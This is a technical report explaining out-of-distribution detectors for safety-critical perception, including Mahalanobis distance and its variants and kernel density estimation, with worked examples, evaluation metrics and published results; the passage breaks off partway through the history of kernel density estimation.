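# Out-of-distribution detection for safety-critical perception: Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation and histogram-based scores

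## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, inputs unlike the data it was trained on. It is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, even an unfamiliar one. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs enough that the network's answer may be unreliable. The problem is most pressing in perception, where a network turns camera images or medical scans into labels that a vehicle, an aircraft or a doctor acts on.

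Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, trained a segmentation network, which labels every point of a scan with the structure it belongs to, on T1-weighted brain MRI images. The network worked well on a T1 test image but badly on a T2-weighted image of the same patient. T1 and T2 weighting are two scanner settings that show the same anatomy with different contrast, with fluid dark in T1 images and bright in T2 images. The bad result was still a complete map of labels with no warning attached, so an automated diagnosis based on it could have gone wrong without anyone noticing. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, still start from the observation that such models can fail silently when clinical data differ from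 training data.

A network's own confidence is a poor warning that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, so that the resulting confidences add up to one. These confidences depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 12, 7 and 7 give the first class a confidence of 98.7%, and so do 2, −3 and −3, although the evidence for that class is much weaker in the second case. Because the confidences of the known classes add up to one, softmax also leaves no share for "none of these". More elaborate uncertainty measures do not reliably help. *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022) reports that the common ones for segmentation networks also failed on unfamiliar scans, with predictions that were confident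 and wrong.

### From input to fallback

An OOD detector is a separate calculation that runs alongside the network. It usually works on a feature vector, the list of numbers that one of the network's layers produces for an input. In an image network, a layer's output is a stack of grids, one per channel. Detectors commonly average each grid to a single number, as Erdil and colleagues do, which reduces a layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 values from 401,408 numbers to 512. Early layers carry raw image detail, and later ones carry something closer to an interpretation. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and found no settled guidance on which layer to use.

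From the feature vector the detector computes a score S(x), a single number for how unusual the input x is. It raises an alarm if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. The detection method determines S, while an engineer chooses λ. Two errors are possible. A false alarm is an ID input that the detector rejects, and a miss is an OOD input that it accepts. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar input. Here a high score always means an unusual one.)

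A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system in operation and can reject an output or trigger a fallback. The detector is only the part of the monitor that raises the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues list the usual fallbacks as switching to a simpler controller, handing over to a human driver, and braking. Each has its own hazards. A handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Most of the studies they reviewed don't cover how the system should respond to an alarm.

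All three detectors in this report are post-hoc, meaning engineers add them to a trained network without retraining it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that retraining can be prohibitively expensive in production. Adding a detector post-hoc also leaves the network's accuracy on its original task unchanged and lets a separate safety team build the detector.

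The drawback is that the detector can use only the information that the network's features preserve. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, all with the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to the standard version's 76%. Above that, it declined slightly on average as accuracy rose, though the decline varied a lot between detectors. A team that swaps in a more accurate network therefore cannot assume that the old detector still works as tested.

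### Changes of appearance and changes of content

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), does not. Fog, darkness, a dirty lens or a new camera can cause this by changing how things look. In what is usually called semantic shift, the input shows something for which the network has no label. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a driving network that has no class for dogs when a dog crosses the road. Terminology varies, though, and they call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known objects in a strange state, such as an overturned truck.

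The distinction affects which fallback can work. A backup sensor or a dehazing filter may help with a foggy image, but a sharper picture of the dog won't help because none of the network's possible outputs is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject inputs that differ from the training data only in appearance. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurred dog as ID because it is still a dog and the classifier should cope. That rule is sensible for ordinary image classification, but it would also count the T2 brain scan as ID, because the scan contains only structures the network knows, even though the network segmented it poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, a model may have to reject anything that departs from its training distribution. The definition at the start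 of this section depends on whether the answer deserves trust, so it counts the T2 scan as OOD. A benchmark built on the OpenOOD rule would count rejecting the scan as a false alarm.

A second division is by distance from the training data, which near-OOD inputs closely resemble and far-OOD inputs clearly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues used photographs of other objects as near-OOD and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. They could not separate near from far by meaning for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection with a thousand classes, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the test sets were sorted.

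According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), post-hoc methods are now highly effective on far-OOD inputs but still degrade on near-OOD ones, which activate much the same features as the known classes. This matters for safety because a car on a public road is more likely to encounter an unusual vehicle (near-OOD) than handwritten digits (far-OOD).

### The training distribution and the operational design domain

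Safety engineers specify the conditions under which a system should work, such as certain roads, a limited amount of rain, and daylight only. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). Being outside the ODD overlaps with being outside the training distribution, but the two are not the same. People write an ODD in terms of weather, road features and traffic, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that this is a different kind of object from a distribution of sensor readings.

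Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate the cases with a traffic-sign reader for the European market:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. Nobody promised that the system would read it.
- A rare European sign, present in only a handful of training images, lies inside the ODD, but the training data barely cover it.
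- Some other European sign is in the training data, and the network failed to learn it anyway because of how the developers tuned the training.

A detector fitted to the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It is unlikely to flag the unlearned sign, because images of that sign were in the training data it treats as normal. Hodge and colleagues count such gaps in learning as OOD with respect to the model. That definition is defensible, but comparing inputs with the training data cannot easily reveal these gaps.

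The mismatch can also run the other way. If developers train a motorway-only system on city streets as well, to get more data, the detector will not raise an alarm when the car leaves the motorway for city streets. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) treats the training set as defining some aspect of the ODD, but the training set does not define all of it, so a system still needs ordinary checks on location, speed and weather. An input can also be OOD but harmless, or ID but dangerous, which matters for the later argument about whether detectors prevent harm.

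### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare detectors by scoring a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs and measuring how well the scores separate the two. The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023) defines both metrics this way, but with the sign of the score reversed.

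Suppose a detector has scored 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs, with these invented results:

| Score | ID inputs with this score | OOD inputs with this score | ID accepted if alarms start just above this score | OOD missed at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 85% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
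| 7 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The lowest threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is just above 4. It produces one false alarm, the ID input with a score of 6. It misses two of the five OOD inputs, those with scores of 3 and 4, so FPR95 is 40%.

To compute AUROC, we count the ID inputs that score below each OOD input, with each tie counting as half. The OOD input at 3 scores above 14 ID inputs and ties with 3, which gives 15.5. The one at 4 scores above 17 and ties with 2, which gives 18. The one at 5 scores above 19, and the two at 7 each score above all 20. The total is 92.5 out of 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.925.

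So a detector with a seemingly good AUROC misses two in five OOD inputs at a common operating point. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no engineer would choose, whereas a device uses only one. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, but that threshold is arbitrary. It rejects 5% of ID inputs, which on a camera delivering 30 frames a second means 1.5 false alarms every second, far too many for most uses. Neither metric depends on how often OOD inputs occur in use, which is usually unknown.

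Erdil and colleagues used softmax confidence to separate T1 from T2 brain scans. The AUROC was 0.73 for one network and 0.42, worse than guessing, for another. On ImageNet, the best post-hoc detector that Zhang and colleagues tested with a standard network reached an AUROC of 0.96 for far-OOD inputs and 0.78 for near-OOD inputs.

The meaning of "false positive rate" (FPR) depends on which inputs the author calls positive. Much of the machine-learning literature, including Erdil and colleagues, treats ID as positive, so a true positive is an accepted ID input and a false positive is a miss, meaning an accepted OOD input. Ferreira and colleagues, writing for safety engineers, call a correctly rejected input a true positive, which makes a false positive a false alarm, meaning a rejected ID input. The convention also changed between versions of the same benchmark. *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ID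 as positive, while version 1.5 defines OOD as positive.

If OOD is the positive class instead, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the table, this requires catching all five OOD inputs, so alarms must start at a score of 3. That threshold also rejects 6 of the 20 ID inputs, giving an FPR95 of 30%, compared with 40% under the other convention for the same detector and scores. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that some papers never state which they use. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score's direction is reversed along with the labels. To avoid confusion, the following sections use the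 terms "false alarms" and "misses", and FPR95 always means the share of OOD inputs missed.

### Three ways of scoring, and what a device demands of them

The detectors compared here differ in how they compute S(x). Mahalanobis distance fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, to the training feature vectors and measures how far a new vector lies from the centre, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each stored training example and adds up the bumps at the new input, which counts as unusual if the total is low. A histogram-based score divides each feature's range into bins, counts the training values in each bin, and adds up how rare the new input's bins are across the features.

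Benchmarks rank detectors by AUROC, but the top-ranked detector may not be the best choice for a safety-critical device, where time and memory are also limited. At 30 frames a second, perception, detection and reaction share about 33 milliseconds, and the detector has to finish within its part of that time on every frame. Published timings seldom show whether a detector can do this. Zhang and colleagues measured average times on batches of 200 images with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and even in that setup some methods took orders of magnitude longer than others. Memory is a constraint because a detector that keeps its training examples has to store them on the device.

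Finally, the detector must be explainable. Before such a system goes into service, its makers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and an assessor has to be able to follow that argument. Hodge and colleagues want the detector's requirement stated as a measurable pair of error rates, because developers can't test against a phrase like "a robust OOD detector". They also see an advantage in unsupervised methods, which use distances and densities without labels, because these methods have few settings to tune and behave in ways people can explain. They caution that such methods often scale badly to large or high-dimensional data and often make assumptions about the data's distribution that may not hold.

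## The case for Mahalanobis distance

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described Mahalanobis distance in 1936. It is attractive for OOD detection because it needs only a few averages and one matrix, which engineers can compute from the training set without further training.

### The algorithm

Engineers fit the detector once, before the system goes into service, using the labelled training images:

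1. Run each training image through the network and record its feature vector z. Most versions use the penultimate layer, the last one before the raw class scores.
2. For each class c, average the feature vectors of that class to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.

The covariance matrix Σ shows how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together. All classes share one Σ because a single class rarely has enough images for a reliable estimate of its own matrix.

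For a new input x with feature vector z, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and takes the smallest as the score:

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

S(x) = the smallest d_c(z) over all classes c

The method takes the smallest class distance because an in-distribution (ID) input should lie close to the mean of one class and may be far from all the others. For microscope images of tissue, *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) instead uses the distance to the class the network predicted, which allows a separate threshold for each class. *MahaVar* (2026) also measures how much the distances vary across all the classes.

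Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, rescales the distance. The effect is the same as rotating the features into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original features, and dividing each squared offset by the variance of its component:

d_c(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

Here D is the number of features, l_i is the offset from the class mean along component i, and λ_i is the variance of that component. An offset of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance if the component's standard deviation is 3, and 900 if it is 0.1.

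Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (6, 0). The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from A's mean. At (2, 2) both features are high, as often happens in training, and the squared Mahalanobis distance to A is 4.4. At (2, −2) one is high and the other low, which is rare, and the squared distance to A is 40. The squared distances to B are 91 for (2, 2) and 20 for (2, −2). Each input's score is the smaller of its two squared distances, so the scores are 4.4 and 20, even though in class A a value of −2 is as common as a value of 2 for either feature alone.

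### Why the distance is also a density

With a shared covariance matrix, this distance score is also a probability model. Suppose the feature vectors of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ. The density of that Gaussian at z is

p(z|c) = (2π)^(−D/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ d_c(z))

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix, a single number for the overall spread. Taking logarithms gives

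log p(z|c) = −½ d_c(z) − K, where K = ½ log |Σ| + (D/2) log 2π

K depends on neither the input nor the class. The class with the smallest distance is therefore also the class with the highest density, and

highest log p(z|c) over all classes = −½ S(x) − K

As S(x) rises, the right-hand side falls, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest score is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest class density. Both methods give the same AUROC and FPR95, and each distance threshold λ has a matching density threshold, exp(−λ/2 − K), that rejects the same inputs. In the example above, the highest class density at (2, 2) is about 2,400 times that at (2, −2).

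The equivalence depends on the shared covariance matrix. If each class had its own, K would differ between classes and the two rankings could disagree. For example, a single feature might have a narrow class (standard deviation 1) and a broad class (standard deviation 10) that are far apart. An input 2 standard deviations from the broad class has a squared distance of 4, and one 2.5 standard deviations from the narrow class has 6.25. The input near the narrow class is therefore more unusual by distance but less unusual by density, because the broad class spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide.

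The score also tracks the highest class density rather than the density of the whole training set, which is the sum of the class densities weighted by how common each class is. Each class density comes from a fitted Gaussian. The score can be computed for features with any distribution, but if they are not Gaussian, its ranking of inputs may differ from a ranking by how common the inputs really are.

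### The 2018 detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this score for neural networks. They also gave a reason to expect Gaussian features from an ordinary classifier. If each class is Gaussian with a shared covariance, the exponent in the density expands to

−½ d_c(z) = −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

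The probability of class c given z is the density of class c at z times the frequency of the class, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. The term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z in the exponent is the same for every class, so it cancels. The result has the same form as a softmax classifier, which exponentiates a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each class and divides by the total over all classes.

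The derivation also shows that the Mahalanobis score keeps a term that softmax confidence loses. This term depends on how far the feature vector lies from the origin, and it cancels in the softmax because softmax confidence depends only on differences between class scores.

However, the argument shows only that Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier can also have features with other distributions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gave a simple example. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might also follow" a Gaussian in each class. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. This is good evidence that the classes are well separated, but weaker evidence that each class is Gaussian. Classification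 only needs the right mean to be the nearest one, whereas OOD detection depends on how far ordinary inputs lie from it.

The full 2018 method had two additions. The first changes every pixel value in the input image by the same small amount before scoring, each in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. In the experiments, this widened the gap between ID and OOD inputs. The second fits a separate set of means and a separate covariance matrix at each of several layers, then takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores.

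Both additions made a large difference. The results below are for a standard image classifier, ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. ODIN is a competing detector that applies a similar nudge and then uses the softmax confidence.

| Detector | OOD inputs missed (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
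| Mahalanobis with input change | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The plain Mahalanobis score performed better than softmax confidence but clearly worse than ODIN. With both additions, the method performed best on every pair of datasets that Lee and colleagues tested. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it missed 9% of scene photographs, compared with 54% for ODIN.

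These results depended on tuning with OOD data. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the nudge using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they then tested on. A real system has no such sample of what it will meet, so Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are ID images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The share of house numbers missed rose from 3.6% to 24% for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 8% to 58% for the CIFAR-100 network. ODIN did even worse when tuned this way, missing 88% for the CIFAR-100 network.

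Later users mostly dropped the layer weights. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left them out because fitting them requires OOD examples, and researchers have since settled on using the final features alone. So "Mahalanobis" now usually refers to the plain version, which came fifth of the six detectors in the table above.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers are far-OOD for a network trained on objects and animals. The plain Mahalanobis score does much worse on near-OOD inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of other classes, as the OOD set. The plain score reached an AUROC of only 0.75.

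To find out why, they split the distance into its principal components. OOD inputs lay clearly further out than ID inputs in the 120 components with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining components, which still made up a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how uninformative features can obscure the difference between ID and OOD inputs. The data had 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two ID classes had means of −1 and 1, and the OOD inputs were centred on −3 and 3. All the other features had a mean of zero. An OOD input is therefore about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 features each add about 1 on average for both ID and OOD inputs, but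 their sum has a standard deviation of about 45, which hides much of the gap of 64. The AUROC was 0.83, even though the first feature alone separates the groups almost perfectly.

Their remedy was to fit one more Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

RMD_c(z) = d_c(z) − d_0(z), where d_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

Here μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The score is again the smallest value over the classes. By the same algebra as before, it ranks inputs by the ratio of the highest class density to the density of the overall Gaussian.

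In the simulation, the classes do not differ in the last 1,023 features, so the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same there and their contributions cancel. In the first feature, the overall Gaussian is much wider because it has to cover both classes. An OOD input at 3 adds 64 to d_c but only about 8 to d_0, so its relative distance is about 56. The relative distances of ID inputs stay near zero, and the AUROC rises to 1.

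The gains on real data were smaller but still substantial. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.53 to 0.69 for a classifier that assigns DNA fragments to classes of bacteria. As the DNA classifier continued training and its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the relative score's AUROC rose along with accuracy and then levelled off.

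The benefit largely disappeared for networks trained first on a very large dataset and then on the task itself. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, reached 0.94 with the plain score and 0.93 with the relative one. Without the training on the task, it reached 0.67 and 0.80. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training removes most of the features that all classes share, leaving little for the subtraction to cancel.

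### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The plain score also works much better with some networks than with others, and classification accuracy doesn't predict which. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why, using 44 public ImageNet classifiers. Its main test set is NINCO, a near-OOD set for ImageNet whose makers checked it to remove images of ImageNet classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs, the plain score missed 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31.3% with ViT-B, an older vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy.

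Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths (Euclidean norms) of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian, these lengths would barely vary, because with 1,024 features the random highs and lows nearly average out. Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, and the lengths of these vectors were tightly bunched. The lengths of the real training vectors varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The ViT-B lengths were roughly what would be expected from a Gaussian.

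The assumption that all classes share a covariance matrix also failed. The squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions and classes, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for ViT-B.

As a result, longer feature vectors got higher scores, whether the input was ID or OOD. To confirm this, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the OOD images by a constant and left the ID vectors unchanged. The detector detected every OOD image at twice the original length, but none from about half the original length down to zero.

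A vector of zeros can pass as normal. Because of how Σ is calculated, the squared distance from training vectors to their own class means averages exactly D, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. An ordinary ID input is therefore some way from its class mean, with small offsets in many directions. A zero vector has no such scatter, so its score, the squared distance from the origin to the nearest class mean, can easily be below the threshold.

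This explains why Mahalanobis detectors often accept black or single-colour images, which look nothing like the training data. Such images cause little activity in the network and so tend to produce short feature vectors. *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, had already found this failure. It is serious for a camera system, because a covered lens or a failed sensor can produce such an image.

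The cure that Müller and Hein propose is to divide every feature vector by its own length, so that only its direction matters:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Engineers compute the class means and the covariance matrix from these unit-length vectors, rescale each new input in the same way, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. With SwinV2-B, the mismatch between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also spread more evenly, with rejected in-distribution images coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

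The table shows the share of OOD inputs missed (FPR95) before and after scaling, both on NINCO alone and averaged over five OOD test sets including NINCO. "Augreg" is a training recipe, and "augreg2" is a later version of it.

| Network | Accuracy | NINCO, before | NINCO, after | Five sets, before | Five sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
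| DeiT3-B | 86.7% | 52.5% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 85.8% | 24.2% | 28.9% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet50 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Scaling improved the five-set average for 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were the two augreg networks in the table and ResNet50. The augreg networks already had nearly constant feature lengths, so scaling had little to correct. ResNet50 improved on NINCO but got worse on the far-OOD sets.

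The two versions of ViT-B show how badly an update to the network can affect the detector. They have the same architecture and began from the same pre-trained network, differing only in the last stage of training. The newer version is slightly more accurate, but without scaling, the detector missed more than twice as many NINCO images with it as with the older version.

Scaling solved the problem of uniform images for only some networks. *In or Out?* provides 17 sets of simple artificial images, and Müller and Hein counted a set as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of its images. With scaling, SwinV2-B went from 10 failed sets to none, but 20 of the 39 networks for which they list results still failed at least one. One version of ConvNeXt improved only from 16 failed sets to 15.

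In their figures, relative Mahalanobis distance without feature scaling missed fewer near-OOD inputs than the plain score (58.8% against 62.5%, averaged over the 44 networks) but slightly more far-OOD inputs (30.5% against 29.1%). That fits how the relative score works, because subtracting d_0 also cancels evidence from inputs that are unusual only in ways unrelated to class. With unit-length features, the two scores missed about the same share of near-OOD inputs (53.3% and 52.9%), and the plain score missed clearly fewer far-OOD inputs (23.0% against 29.3%). So once the features are scaled, these averages give little reason to prefer the relative score.

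### Later tests

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found a smaller benefit from scaling to unit length. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, they tested 12 transformers on the same five OOD sets, and scaling reduced the average share of misses only from 37.2% to 36.0%. Softmax confidence missed 52.7%, so the Mahalanobis score was much better with or without scaling.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of networks. The 12 transformers include none from the Swin or ConvNeXt families, where Müller and Hein found some of their largest gains. But this cannot explain all of it, because the results also differ for a DeiT3 network of the kind in the table above. Janiak and colleagues measured an improvement of 2 points, compared with 7 points for Müller and Hein.

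Janiak and colleagues also tried partial scaling, in which they divide each vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a β of 1 gives it unit length. The best β varied widely between networks and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative, which stretches long vectors further. They devised a rule for choosing β from ID data alone, which reduced the average to 35.3%. They conclude that Mahalanobis detection is "not universally reliable" because it depends so heavily on the network's features, and the evidence from both groups supports this.

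The method remains competitive on the hardest current tests, but no detector does well on them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark of OOD images found inside ImageNet's own validation set. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for six of the eight networks tested, and all six of these scores used features scaled to unit length. The margins over the runner-up were small, at 2 to 3 points in the two cases reported. Even the best combination, a very large network with the relative score on scaled features, missed 64.4% of the OOD images.

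### What its supporters claim

Supporters of Mahalanobis distance make three main claims, one of which is that it needs no tuning. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the version with unit-length features as having no hyperparameters, or settings for an engineer to choose. This is true of the formula, and it is an advantage for safety work, where there may be no OOD examples to tune on. The 2018 method that made the score well known did have hyperparameters. In practice, engineers must still choose which layer to use and whether to scale the features. Some implementations also add a small constant to keep the covariance matrix invertible, such as the 0.00001 in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026). The scaling decision, at least, does not require OOD data, because a team can check on its own training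 set whether the feature lengths vary more than the fitted Gaussians predict.

Another argument for Mahalanobis distance is that the model is small and does not grow with the number of training images. The detector stores one mean per class and one shared matrix, about two million numbers for 1,000 classes and 1,024 features. Lee and colleagues also showed that engineers can add a new class by calculating its mean and updating the matrix, without retraining the network. The simple structure should help an assessor too. For any alarm, an engineer can look up the nearest class mean and, because the squared distance is a sum over principal components, the components that contributed most. However, those components rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise in the image, so an assessor learns more about how the distance was calculated than about what in the image made it large.

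The remaining claim is that the score accounts for correlations between features, as in the example of (2, 2) and (2, −2). A comparison by Müller and Hein suggests that this matters in practice. They tested a cosine score, which measures the angle between a feature vector and a reference vector for each class. Like Mahalanobis++, the cosine score ignores the feature vector's length, but it doesn't use the covariance matrix. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ missed fewer OOD images than the cosine score for 42 of the 44 networks. With SwinV2-B, it missed 31.3%, compared with 45.9% for the cosine score.

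## The case for kernel density estimation

Müller and Hein found networks whose features have heavier tails than a Gaussian and spread differently from class to class. Kernel density estimation (KDE) can model such features because it does not assume a shape in advance. It builds the density from the training examples, so the estimate can follow two separate clusters, a long tail or a curved band of points. It also needs no class labels, so engineers can use it with networks that do not classify whole images, such as those that segment brain scans.

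### The estimator, the kernel and the bandwidth

Engineers store n training examples x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers. To estimate the density at a new input x, the detector places a bump on every stored example and averages the heights of the bumps at x:

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/hᵈ) · K(‖x − xᵢ‖ / h)

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. The factor 1/hᵈ keeps the total probability at one. A low density means an unusual input, so the score is S(x) = −log p̂(x).

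Suppose a single feature took the values 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 in training. The table compares the estimated densities at three new values from a Gaussian kernel at two bandwidths and from one Gaussian fitted to all five training values.

| New value | KDE, h = 0.5 | KDE, h = 2 | Single fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.195 | 0.112 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| 12 | 0.000000000000002 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

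The value 5 lies in the gap between the clusters. The nearest training values, 3 and 7, are each 2 away, which is four bandwidths when h is 0.5. Their bumps therefore add almost nothing at 5, and the kernel density estimate there is about 1,800 times lower than at 2.5. The fitted Gaussian, however, has its mean at 4.2, so it ranks 5 as the most ordinary of the three values.

With h = 2, the bumps overlap and fill most of the gap, so the density at 2.5 is only 1.4 times the density at 5. Too small a bandwidth is just as harmful. With h = 0.1, the density is 0.8 at the stored value 2 but only 0.000006 at 2.5, so a detector would probably reject an ordinary input because it fell between two stored ones.

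The bandwidth matters much more than the kernel. The textbook chapter *Estimating Distributions and Densities* (Shalizi, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb for one dimension, h = 1.06 · σ · n^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the data and n is the number of data points. For the five values above it gives about 2.1, close to the bandwidth that filled the gap. The rule is optimal when the data are Gaussian, an assumption KDE was meant to avoid.

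Cross-validation is a safer way to choose the bandwidth. It leaves out each training example in turn, estimates the density there from the others, and uses the results to find the bandwidth with the smallest estimated error. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Density Estimation* illustrate this with 1,000 draws from a broad bell curve topped by five narrow spikes. Cross-validation gave a bandwidth of 0.05, which produced a reasonable estimate. A bandwidth ten times larger smoothed too much, and one ten times smaller smoothed too little.

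According to the notes, cross-validation also picks a bandwidth of zero if the data contain ties. Network features could well contain ties, since many networks set negative values to exactly zero, and a channel that does not respond to an image then averages to zero.

### From 12 dimensions to 512

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1992, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* drew on kernel density estimation (KDE) to build a classifier that could reject kinds of fault it had not been trained on, and tested it on a NASA diagnosis task. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of a network's output, using a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Bishop applied KDE directly to the network's inputs, which Erdil and colleagues point out was feasible because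 there were only 12.

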